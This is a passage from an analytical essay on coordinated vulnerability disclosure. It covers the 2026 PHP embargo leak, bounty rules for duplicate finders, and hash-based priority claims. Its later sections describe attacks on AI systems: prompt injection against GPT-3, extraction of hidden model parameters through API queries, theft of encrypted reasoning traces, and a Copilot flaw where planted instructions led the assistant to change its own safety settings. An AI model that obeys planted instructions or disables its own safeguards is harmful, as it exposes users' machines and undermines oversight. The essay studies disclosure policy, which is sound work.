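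Chainguard's images revealed the most because they contained the fix. An attacker could locate the flaw by comparing the compiled program with the previous version, though this is slower than reading a source code patch. Attackers had a little over six hours to do this while most PHP users still had no fix.

### Had attacks already begun?

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said they had. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had spoken to several researchers before deciding to release the fix, that he had released it to everyone, not only to customers, and that he had told the embargo group immediately afterwards. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* relays a POLITICO interview in which Lorenc, who had by then apologised, maintained that his evidence justified the release and denied that he had made other defenders' work harder. He conceded that the amount of evidence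 needed for such a decision is a "grey area".

The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally and disregarding weeks of work by many parties. Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, said she was disappointed and hoped the two organizations could rebuild trust. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the exploit reports Lorenc relied on do not hold up.

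The best evidence for Lorenc's claim comes from Amazon. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found an attempt on October 17 against a *honeypot*, a decoy server that records attacks. Amazon suspected a hostile actor because the attempt came through an anonymising network, but it could not tell how that person had learned of the flaws. The attempt came three days before posts spread the CVE numbers, so those posts cannot explain it. Either somebody else had found at least one of the flaws, or information had leaked despite the embargo. Amazon published this after the patch, so it was not among Lorenc's reasons unless he had heard of it privately.

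Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement. That period began at about 04:00, nearly four hours before Chainguard's release, and ended more than six hours after it. The total therefore does not show how many attempts came before the release.

Lorenc was probably right that somebody was trying to use the flaws before he acted, but the evidence that anyone was succeeding is much weaker. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most of the public exploits did not work reliably on real systems, partly because servers place programs at random positions in memory.

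### The damage

On October 21, the European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. According to TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı*, the FBI gave the same advice to anyone who could not update immediately. The Netherlands closed DigiD, which its citizens use to log in to government services. Norway's login service for schools and universities went down, as did some Finnish government sites. By October 22, Britain had taken 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

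Taking a site offline reveals nothing about the flaw, so it was a sensible mitigation for sites that could tolerate the downtime. But operators had to know what software they were running, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP.

Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by October 22. Confirmed break-ins came much later. On October 24, WIRED reported that the Foundation knew of no successful attack. The American cyber agency CISA confirmed exploitation on October 26, according to Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense* (2026). Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reported that a researcher had recorded attackers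 running code on honeypots, but that nobody could yet name a victim. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warned that confirmed cases usually surface weeks or months later.

Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers had been exploiting the flaws in Check Point's security gateways since October 30, installing backdoors and tools that destroy data. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on November 19 that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security firm Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls. More than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched.

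The earliest known attack dates for Check Point's gateways are nine days after the official patch. Anyone could study the patch by then, so Chainguard's six-hour head start probably made little difference to those attacks. The leaks more likely contributed to the rush of October 21, when administrators had to act on rumours, a video and a notice without details.

### Several finders, a slow fix and many embargo holders

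Little of the known harm came from having several finders. Neither Calif nor Wiz tried to publish first, and about 15 people worked on the cause and the fix almost daily for several weeks, without contracts between the companies. The reports also convinced maintainers who had hesitated for two years. Calif's video was a mistake, but Calif could have made the same mistake as the only finder. The October 17 attempt may be an exception, if the person behind it found the flaw independently.

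The slow fix contributed more to the danger. If PHP had repaired the memory flaw in 2024 or 2025, Calif and Wiz would not have found it in 2026. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed its security team's decision-making and a lack of resources. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

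Nobody in 2024 knew how to attack the flaw. Tzadik told WIRED that an attacker could not have used it, "at least, not a human one". But that judgement became outdated as AI models improved, and no deadline forced anyone to revisit it. Deadlines from CERT/CC and Project Zero start when an outsider reports a flaw, but the maintainers had found this one themselves. Projects could set a date for reviewing any unfixed flaw, and also review it whenever much stronger tools become available. PHP's security team instead plans to decide by majority and involve the Foundation's leadership earlier, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*.

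PHP took 71 days to release the patch after Calif reported the flaw, because the repair required major changes to the engine. That is within Project Zero's current 90-day deadline. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired on September 25, and the 30-day deadline that Project Zero plans for 2028 on September 10. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public almost six weeks before the patch.

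The large number of embargo holders explains most of what happened on the last day. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists 11 organisations that worked with Wiz on the response, including Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and PHP's own team. Linux distributors and companies that support old versions of PHP also had the patch. CERT/CC's example of leaks assumes that each party leaks independently. In the PHP case, the first leak probably made the later ones more likely, and Chainguard's release came less than 17 hours after the numbers spread. Once part of a secret is out, the remaining holders have less to protect and more to gain from being first with a fix or a headline. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises this kind of race among people with privileged knowledge, and notes that the Traffic Light Protocol, the labels that security teams use to mark who may see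 what, is not legally binding. The labels also can't guide someone like petecooper if they are lost before the news reaches him.

### Who may end a shared embargo?

PHP's notice of October 20 allowed early release if details of either flaw became public or if someone found attackers exploiting them. The decision was up to PHP's security team. Lorenc believed the second condition had been met, but he published first and told the group afterwards.

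The earlier calculation about publishing only a mitigation, adapted to this case, shows why one distributor should rarely decide alone. Let *H* now be the chance that attackers already have a working exploit, *m* the share of servers that an early release protects before the agreed time, and *q* the chance that the release lets attackers who lack an exploit build one in that time. The release adds (1 − *H*)*q* to the attackers' chances, so it is better than waiting when

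*H* > *q*(1 − *m*) / (*q* + *m* − *qm*).

Suppose, using two invented figures, that Chainguard's images protected 1% of PHP servers and that attackers had a one in five chance of turning the compiled fix into an exploit within six hours. Lorenc would then have needed to be about 95% sure that attackers already had a working exploit. If PHP had instead released the patch to everyone, and 40% of servers had updated at once, the threshold would have been 60%, even if every attacker could immediately build an exploit from the patch. In the formula, a few secret attackers do as much harm as a crowd, so these thresholds are probably too low.

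Chainguard's customers were protected, but most of the added risk fell on everyone else. A distributor in that position will tend to find weak evidence convincing, even if it acts in good faith. The maintainers, or a coordinator they name in advance, are better placed to decide because they can release the patch to everyone at the same time.

They still need to be able to decide quickly. Any embargo holder who sees an attack should send the captured request to the maintainers, who can run it against patched and unpatched copies of PHP. If the request works only on the unpatched copy, the embargo should end as soon as the patch can go out. Rumours, CVE numbers and exploits that fail this test may justify an earlier date, as they did on October 20, but they do not justify one holder releasing the patch alone. The agreement should name someone who can answer at any hour, and a deputy. While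 waiting for an answer, a distributor can advise its customers to go offline without showing anyone the patch.

The holders should also agree on who watches for attacks. Amazon was helping with the response and had the October 17 attempt in its records. If its analysts had recognised the attempt that day and PHP had confirmed that it worked, the maintainers would have had a reason, three days before the CVE numbers leaked, to speed up the release.

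## Who gets the credit and the reward?

Calif and Wiz worked together on the PHP repair, but each drew up its own timeline of its findings. Scientists have long kept similar records for similar reasons. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science contains thousands of cases of researchers independently making similar discoveries. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 examples in 1922. Merton thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem, and he pointed out that scholars kept rediscovering this idea as well.

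Merton had gone further in 1961, hypothesizing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that a discovery with only one discoverer is the case that needs explaining. This is hard to test because people stop looking once a discovery is published or a flaw is patched. RAND's private stock of flaws comes closer to a test, since outsiders didn't know the flaws had already been found and had no reason to stop looking. Outsiders disclosed fewer than 6% of those flaws within a year, but *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) puts the share at about 40% over 14 years. Merton's hypothesis therefore looks more plausible over decades than over a 90-day embargo.

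Merton called multiple discoveries an occupational hazard, because few scientists stay calm when they learn that their long, hard work is "only" a rediscovery. He had argued in 1957 that recognition for originality is the main reward science offers, and a second discoverer gets little of it. Yet a second discovery is useful because, as Merton also observed, a result with several discoverers is more likely to come into general use quickly. The outside reports that moved PHP's maintainers to act are an example.

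### What finders stand to gain

Some finders live on bounties. Future employers can check a finder's credit in the advisory and the CVE record. Academics need papers, and conference reviewers mostly want new results. Security companies want publicity, which can be worth more to them than a bounty.

The desire for publicity can also lead companies to claim too much. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* describes a blog post in which Wiz said its AI agent had found a serious flaw in code from the data company Snowflake. The flaw was real, but the post also implied that GitHub's AI assistant had written the faulty code. Wiz corrected the post after readers traced the code to a Snowflake engineer.

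When only the first report earns a bounty, finders hurry to tell the vendor, which mostly helps users because the repair starts sooner. Finders also rush to publish because the first to do so gets the fame, and this can break an embargo. The two rewards may go to different people. Google's finder got the official credit for Heartbleed, but the public knows the flaw by the name and website that Codenomicon gave it.

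Suppose the maintainers of the image library pay only for the first report. When the security company learns that its report is a duplicate, it has lost the bounty and probably the official credit. It therefore has no financial reason to keep quiet, and the only reward left is publicity, which it can get by publishing on Friday.

### The rules in force

Bounty programmes usually pay only for the first valid report. The blockchain data provider Dune pays nothing for a flaw that another researcher or its own staff has already found. Google's *Duplicates*, an older page for bug hunters, acknowledges how frustrating this is. Some people had spent weeks on a bug that someone else reported days, hours or, in one case, seconds before them.

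Requiring a report to be valid limits how much a finder can gain by rushing. According to Oyama and colleagues, GitHub has required a working demonstration of every reported bug since May 2026. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) likewise announced higher standards for quality and novelty. A rule like GitHub's prevents a finder from claiming priority with a vague note, but a finder who skips careful analysis may still beat one who does it.

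Programmes must also decide which reports describe the same flaw. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of a researcher who files 50 reports because 50 pages of a website lack the same protection. If one code change protects them all, Bugcrowd rewards the first report and marks the other 49 as duplicates. HackerOne, a competing platform, is more generous in such cases. It suggests paying in full for roughly the first three distinct reports, which establish the pattern, and after that only for reports that add information useful for the repair.

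A second finder may want proof that the first report exists. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets each programme choose whether to show the second finder the original report or only its number. GitLab normally keeps the original private because it publishes the details 30 days after the patch anyway.

Under its *HackerOne Process*, GitLab pays for some duplicate reports. If a new report shows that GitLab wrongly dismissed an earlier one, GitLab reopens the earlier report and also rewards the new one, with $100 for a low-severity flaw and the usual initial payment for a more serious one. It also thanks the second finder in the CVE credits and in its blog post. If a second report shows that a flaw is more harmful than the first report showed, GitLab pays the second finder the difference between the two rewards. GitLab is thus paying second finders for the service Merton described, which is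 getting a known result taken seriously.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to pay only the first person to report a flaw. Mozilla's *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) replaced this "first reporter wins" policy with one that split the bounty among everyone who reported the flaw within 72 hours of the first report. One reason was that people who ran automated tests on new versions kept losing to someone who had reported a few hours earlier. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* now sets the limit at 48 hours. If one report is better than the other, Mozilla splits the amount the weaker one deserves and pays extra for the better one.

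In an audit contest, many people examine the same code during a fixed period. HackenProof's *Judging / Triaging* states that a contest report marked as a duplicate can still earn a bounty.

CVE numbers identify flaws, so a second finder doesn't get a second number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the organisations that assign the numbers. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes a provision from version 4.0 that allows only one number when several products are vulnerable because they share code. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* provides for resolving duplicates, which can arise when two organisations each assign a number without talking to each other, as happened with Heartbleed before the issuers resolved it.

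A single CVE record can credit several parties and list a role for each, such as finder, reporter or coordinator. Microsoft was already crediting more than one party for some flaws in 2002. Equal credit costs a vendor nothing, so it is a sensible default for independent finders who reported before publication, even when only one of them receives the bounty.

### A $10,000 bounty and two reports

Suppose two finders independently report the same flaw two days apart, and the vendor has $10,000 to pay. It could give everything to the first finder, or split the money equally if the second report arrives within three days. It could also use a declining share, under which the second finder gets half for a report at the same moment and $500 less for each day after that. With a gap of *d* days, up to ten, the second finder receives

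$5,000 × (1 − *d*/10).

The table's last column shows what the first finder would lose by testing the flaw for three more days and so reporting it one day after the other finder.

| Rule | First finder | Second finder | Cost to the first finder of three more days' testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takes all | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Equal split within three days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Declining share over ten days | $6,000 | $4,000 | $1,500 |

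First-takes-all rewards only speed. The equal split leaves time for careful work but gives the first finder no bonus for letting the repair start two days sooner. Its cutoff is also abrupt, since a report after 71 hours earns $5,000 and one after 73 hours earns nothing. The declining share still rewards an early report, but an hour's delay reduces the reward only slightly.

Finders don't know whether they have a rival, so first-takes-all puts much more pressure on them when duplicates are common. In the Chrome records of Herr and colleagues, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month, or about 0.23% per day. For a typical flaw of that kind, waiting one more day costs the finder about $23 on average. Anand's shopping flaw drew ten other reports in six weeks. At that rate, the chance that somebody else reports it on a given day is 21%, and waiting that day costs about $2,100 on average.

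Sharing the money can also reward the collusion that CERT/CC has seen, in which finders pass a report around before submitting it. If a vendor paid every finder in full, each friend who filed the report would bring in another $10,000. Splitting a single $10,000 reward removes that gain unless someone outside the group also found the vulnerability. If a finder, a friend and an honest rival all file, the finder and friend together get $6,667, while the finder alone would have received $5,000. With eight friends, the group would get $9,000 and the rival $1,000. Paying only the first two reports doesn't solve this, because a friend can take second place and leave the rival with nothing.

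A vendor that splits bounties should therefore ask for evidence of separate work, such as test files, notes or the log of an AI tool's search. Finders can fake these, but faking them for eight friends takes effort. The vendor should also wait until the agreed publication date to pay the second finder's share, and pay it only if that finder has kept the embargo. Under this rule, the security company would have risked losing up to $5,000 by publishing on Friday, and the maintainers would have paid nothing extra.

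### More searchers, smaller prizes

Oyama and colleagues mathematically analyse the race for a bounty, in which only the first valid report earns the reward. A researcher's chance of being first depends on how hard they search compared with everyone else, including attackers.

A simplified version without attackers shows how duplicates affect effort. Suppose a flaw certainly exists and *n* equally capable researchers look for it. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning a prize worth *V*, which includes both money and reputation. In the model, effort *a* costs ½*ca*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* measures how difficult the search is, and researchers choose their effort so that the expected reward is exactly twice its cost. This gives

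*V*/*n* = *ca*<sup>2</sup>, so *a* = √(*V*/(*cn*)).

If the number of researchers grows from 10 to 40, each one's expected share of a $10,000 prize falls from $1,000 to $250. Each then searches half as hard, so total searching only doubles. There is some evidence of this dilution on real platforms. According to Oyama and colleagues, Zrahia and co-authors found that valid duplicates rose disproportionately when the pandemic brought more researchers to a bounty platform.

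A vendor that receives many duplicate reports can end up worse off if it reduces the number of researchers. In the full model's main example, rules against spam make it harder to take part, and the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert is first to find a flaw more often, in 2.3% of cases instead of 1.7%. But researchers search less in total, and attackers, who aren't bound by the platform's rules, find more flaws first. A drop in duplicates can therefore reflect less searching by defenders. The vendor benefits from the rules only if reading reports is expensive enough.

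The figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that attackers and researchers look for the same flaws, which RAND doubted. Oyama and colleagues' discussion of reputation is more useful. They cite Sridhar and Ng, who studied more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programmes, found that higher bounties attracted few additional reports, and inferred that researchers mainly want things other than money. If so, naming the second finder in the advisory may do more to keep that person searching than a small share of the bounty would.

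### Proving a date without revealing the flaw

Scientists once used anagrams to establish that they had made a discovery first. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the sentence two years later. The method was unreliable because the same letters can form more than one sentence. When Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn, Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a claim about two moons of Mars.

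A hash, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic uses in its public ledger, does the same job properly. The finder writes the full report *m*, generates a long random string *r*, joins the two and computes

*h* = H(*r* + *m*),

where the plus sign means "followed by" and H is a public hash function such as SHA-256. The finder posts *h* somewhere with a date that others trust, such as a public mailing list. After the embargo, the finder publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the hashes match, the report existed on the earlier date, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

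Without the random string, an attacker could work out a short text from its hash by guessing. Suppose the image library has 5,000 functions and there are 40 common kinds of flaw. If a finder hashes only a standard phrase naming the kind of flaw and the function, an attacker has 200,000 phrases to try, which a laptop can do in about a second. Adding a random string of 128 bits gives each phrase more than 10<sup>38</sup> possible hashes, too many for anyone to try.

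A matching hash proves only that somebody had the text by that date. That person may have hashed a leaked report instead of finding the vulnerability independently, and others may have had the same text. A dishonest finder could also hash a thousand guesses and reveal only the one that turns out to be right. Vendors can guard against this by accepting only hashes of detailed reports with a working test file.

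A hash also doesn't get the flaw repaired. If it were enough to win the credit, a finder could claim priority and then keep the flaw secret for years. It should count only if the finder reports the flaw promptly, with an exception when the vendor causes the delay. Apple, for example, now limits how many reports one researcher can have open. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, describes how Bynario, a security company of seven people, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks. When it tried to report five of them, the limit initially stopped it. Bynario could have used a hash to record the date of its findings while it asked Apple for a higher limit.

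### Papers by several teams

Meltdown and Spectre were joint papers by teams that had found the vulnerabilities independently, so the teams shared credit for being first. Teams that prefer to write separately can agree to publish on the same day and cite each other. Both solutions require the teams to know about each other, and a joint paper still needs a first author.

Some journals and conferences protect researchers who did not know about a rival's work. In a 2018 editorial, *The Importance of Being Second*, the journal *PLOS Biology* said it would consider a study even if another team had published similar results up to six months earlier. The editors saw such a study as valuable confirmation of the first. Machine-learning conferences have used shorter periods. In 2024 NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a submission by comparing it with work that had appeared online within two months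 of it. NeurIPS still expected authors to discuss such work, and treated anything that had influenced them as prior work. The guide for ICLR 2025 set the period at four months for published papers.

These periods can run out before an embargo ends. Suppose the security company publishes a paper on its Friday, 11 days after the university's report, and the university waits until day 90 to submit its own, 79 days after the company's paper. A four-month or six-month rule would still protect the university, but a two-month rule would not. The Meltdown embargo lasted 216 days, longer than any of the three periods. The university could submit its paper during the embargo, but then the reviewers would also know about the flaw.

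Conferences could remove this penalty by dating each team's work from the day it reported the flaw to the vendor. Any team that reported before the first publication would qualify as concurrent, however long the embargo lasted. The report date would also help expose copying, which has become easier now that a language model can help turn someone else's result into a new paper within weeks.

Even a generous rule for scooped papers would leave some pressure to rush. It protects the second team's paper from rejection but can't make readers cite both papers equally or journalists mention both teams. It helps academics most, because they have the most to lose from a rejected paper. Companies that announce flaws on their own blogs don't need a journal's approval, so the image library's maintainers would have to offer the company something else, such as equal credit in the advisory and a share of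 the bounty.

### When everyone ran the same model

Suppose a new AI model comes out and 50 people each spend $300 running it on the image library. They all find the same flaw, and the maintainers pay $10,000 for it. The finders have spent $15,000 in total and won an average of $200 each. The maintainers have 50 reports to read, although they could have run the model once themselves for $300. Under first-takes-all, the winner is probably whoever got access to the model first, so winning is weak evidence of skill.

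Current programmes have responded to AI-assisted reports mainly with rules on volume and quality. Oyama and colleagues list several: Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment, Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam, and Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. None of these rules determines who deserves credit when 50 good reports describe the same flaw. GitLab's procedure for duplicates makes no exception for AI tools, so the first report would normally take precedence.

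The participant writing as ROI AI in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* suggested that maintainers who dislike giving CVE credit for "time and tokens" could put several issues under one CVE number. Maintainers would then have fewer credits to give, but the numbers would be less useful, because an administrator who had fixed one of the issues could no longer say clearly which ones remained.

Rewarding what people add to the model's output makes more sense. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, build a test file, work out how much harm an attacker could do and perhaps write a patch. Mozilla already pays extra for the better report, and GitLab pays for showing greater harm. The advisory can credit everyone who independently reported the flaw before publication and also name the model, since "tool" is one of the roles in the CVE format. Readers can tell from a very long list that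 the flaw was easy to find.

Vendors can avoid much of the problem by running the popular models on their own code before outsiders do. Dune's rule already excludes flaws that its own staff have found. Such a rule invites suspicion, because a vendor could save money by falsely claiming it already knew. To address this, the vendor could publish a hash of each internal finding on the day of the discovery and reveal every finding after the repair.

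## What changes when the flaw is in an AI model?

Anyone who installs the image library's patch is safe from that flaw. A flaw in an AI model can seldom be fixed so completely, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model to resist an attack, filter its inputs and outputs, or remove a feature, but often this only makes the attack rarer or harder to carry out.

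When the flaw is in an AI model, an embargo that waits for a patch has no natural end. Maintainers also can't test for duplicates in the usual practical way, by checking whether the patch for one report fixes the other. Reports are harder to reproduce too, because an attack may work in some attempts and fail in others, and companies can change a model without changing its name.

Models trained separately by different companies can share a weakness without sharing any code. CVE numbers are a poor fit for such weaknesses because a CVE record normally lists the affected versions of particular products. No single company is responsible for the fix, so there may be no obvious place to report it.

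Companies that run their own models can change a model or its interface for every customer at once, without waiting for distributors or users to install anything. They can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

### Prompt injection in 2022

In 2022, companies were starting to build products on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold access to. A typical product added a customer's text to the company's instructions and sent both to the model. In *prompt injection*, the customer's text also contains instructions, and the model follows those instead of the company's.

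Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about the problem on May 3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent further examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on May 19.

The data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples of the same problem on Twitter on September 11 or 12 (accounts differ). On September 12, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named it "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program mistakes a user's text for part of a database command. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and users soon made it post whatever they liked.

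Preamble made its report public on September 22. Its researcher Jon Cefalu wrote in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that the company did so because the problem was widely reported and people were already using the attack. He also wrote that he had been the first to discover it.

Others divided the credit differently. The Decoder wrote that Goodside "first became aware of the problem". Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credited Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI and Goodside with the public release. Selvi's version fits the dates better, although it could imply that Goodside released Cefalu's discovery. There is no sign that Goodside knew of the private report, and Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says that more researchers found the vulnerability. Preamble's emails are good evidence that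 Cefalu knew of the problem by May 3, but they can't show that nobody knew earlier.

The two discoveries were harder to connect because the flaw had no name. Preamble also had a preprint on it, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, but someone searching for what Goodside had described would not easily have recognised it from that title. Willison later added a link to the preprint after somebody mentioned it on Hacker News.

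### What four months of secrecy achieved

Preamble says there was no quick fix, so the flaw was still unfixed when others found it. A few days after Goodside's posts, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

Companies building on GPT-3 could also have protected users by keeping secrets out of their instructions and limiting what their programs did with the model's answers. A private report to OpenAI did not reach them. If Preamble had set a 90-day deadline, it would have expired on August 1, six weeks before Goodside's posts.

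An earlier announcement would also have taught attackers the method, which took no programming skill to copy. But that simplicity also made it more likely that others would soon find the method, which favours an early warning. It is less clear that enough companies would have acted on the warning, since the recruitment startup released its bot days after Goodside had made the problem public.

For a flaw like prompt injection, the embargo should last only as long as it takes to prepare advice for the companies that use the model. Waiting for a fix would have kept them uninformed for years. Simon Willison had first hoped to solve the problem by separating instructions from data, but in April 2023 he said this looked extremely difficult or impossible with existing language models.

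### Hidden model parameters in 2024

In the other historical case, two teams worked out how to learn secret details of models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, by sending ordinary paid queries. One of these details was a model's *width*, the number of values it uses internally to represent a piece of text, which gives a clue to its total size.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) also recovered a model's entire final layer, up to a mathematical transformation. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more recent model, for under $1,000.

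| | Carlini and colleagues | Finlayson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When they tested it | Working demonstration in November 2023 | Queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo on February 1–19, 2024 |
| Notice to vendors | December 2023, to every service they knew was vulnerable and several others | None mentioned in their discussion of harms and mitigations |
| Width of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Published as about 4,096 |
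| Credit to the other team | Describe its paper as concurrent work that found the same vulnerability | Cite its paper and OpenAI's apparent response to it |
| View of the discovery | A vulnerability to fix | Arguably a feature, because it makes vendors more accountable |

Carlini's team included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It ran the tests with OpenAI's permission, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. In a web post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team wrote that it had known the basic method since 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023. After the standard 90 days, Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on March 3. Both companies restricted the use of two settings in the same query. Anthropic had never offered one of those settings, so its models were not vulnerable.

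Both papers came out later in March. The timing was fortunate, because Finlayson's team was collecting its data during the embargo. If it had published in February, it would have revealed the method before OpenAI's change. A vendor can't match two teams' reports if one team never reports its finding, and a team that regards its discovery as a feature has little reason to report it.

### What the second paper revealed

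OpenAI's request to withhold the model's width kept the confirmed figure private, but the public still learned the approximate width. Finlayson's team measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 and guessed that the true value was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors could only push the measurement up. The guess is plausible but uncertain. Carlini's team, which tested an earlier version of the model, had an exact figure that OpenAI had confirmed.

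In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the new restriction did not make the attack impossible, and estimate that it made the attack about ten times as expensive. The second paper, by Finlayson and colleagues, weakened the fix more by describing a shortcut. After some initial work on a model, each further reading of its full output needed a number of queries that grew with the model's width instead of its vocabulary. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, that is roughly 24 times fewer queries. They also pointed out that whoever did the initial work could publish the result for others to reuse.

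Two reports of the same faulty line of code usually need the same correction, but two finders may extract the same secret from an AI model by methods that a fix affects very differently. A vendor that knows of both finders should therefore test a partial fix against both methods.

The teams mostly agreed that the harm was limited. Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and Finlayson's team argued that knowing the width would not let a competitor copy the model. But they disagreed about what vendors should do. Finlayson's team wanted vendors to keep their interfaces unchanged. Customers could then use the method to detect unannounced changes to a model, and auditors could use it to catch a company selling someone else's model as its own. Carlini's team wanted safer interfaces, though it accepted that removing the settings entirely would break legitimate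 uses. A coordinator could have helped the teams agree on a date, but probably not on whether the width should stay secret.

### Several finders of a Copilot flaw in 2025

Microsoft had an easier case in 2025, because the flaw was in the software around a model. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, could change its own safety settings without asking the user. An attacker who planted instructions in the material it read could use this to take over the user's computer.

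Johann Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29. He says in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that Microsoft reproduced the attack and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. He thanks Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, who had reported the same flaw, and Ari Marzuk, who seemed to have found it in parallel. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved a single CVE number on July 9 and published it on August 12, the day of the patch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) lists Rehberger and three others under that number.

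This is close to how the image library's maintainers should treat their two finders. Microsoft told Rehberger, though only after some weeks, that it already knew about the flaw, and nobody published before the patch. "Already tracking" could mean either that another finder had reported the flaw first or that Microsoft's own staff had found it.

The patch covered Microsoft's product, but similar weaknesses remained in other companies' tools. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes related problems in programming tools from several developers. The researcher behind that report concluded that nobody could eliminate this class of flaws in the short term, because the tools' designers had not planned for AI assistants.

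Vendors and finders also disagree about what counts as a flaw and what is normal behaviour. In July 2025 the security company Tenable contacted GitHub about another way to plant instructions for Copilot, in the name of a file. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor will not release a fix. The vendor thinks a setting that asks users whether they trust a project already deals with the risk, so it does not consider this a security issue. It would presumably give a second finder the same answer, however many people had noticed the problem.

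### A rejected report in 2026

AI companies hide most of a model's reasoning from their customers, but they send it in encrypted form to the customers' programs so that the programs can return it when the conversation continues. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that this encrypted text was not tied to the conversation or account it came from.

Green reported this to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bounty programmes. According to his blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), OpenAI said it could not reproduce the report. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's answer reasonable because he had not managed to extract anything important. He took the two replies as permission to publish.

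By August, another team had turned his idea into a working attack that recovered hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, reports finding 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in records of AI agents' work that people had posted publicly. The team told the affected companies before publishing. All of them acknowledged the report, and the attacks no longer work.

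The team started from Green's post, so this was not an independent discovery. But Panfilov and colleagues write that many researchers responded by sharing reports of similar techniques. Some may have found the weakness on their own and either never reported it or reported it and received the same answer as Green.

A vendor that rejects a report gives up its best argument for an embargo. If it is unsure about the report, it can decline to pay a bounty but still ask the finder to wait a few weeks while it tests the idea on its other models. It should also tell the original finder if someone later shows that the flaw is serious, much as GitLab reopens reports that it wrongly dismissed.

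### Who tells the other developers?

Google's models had the weakness too, but Green had written only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' own programmes largely leave it to the finder to notify other affected companies. A company that receives two reports can tell both finders that they overlap, as Microsoft partly did, but a report sent to one company does not automatically reach its competitors. Carlini's team wrote to every service it thought might be affected. A finder with less time or fewer contacts may miss some.

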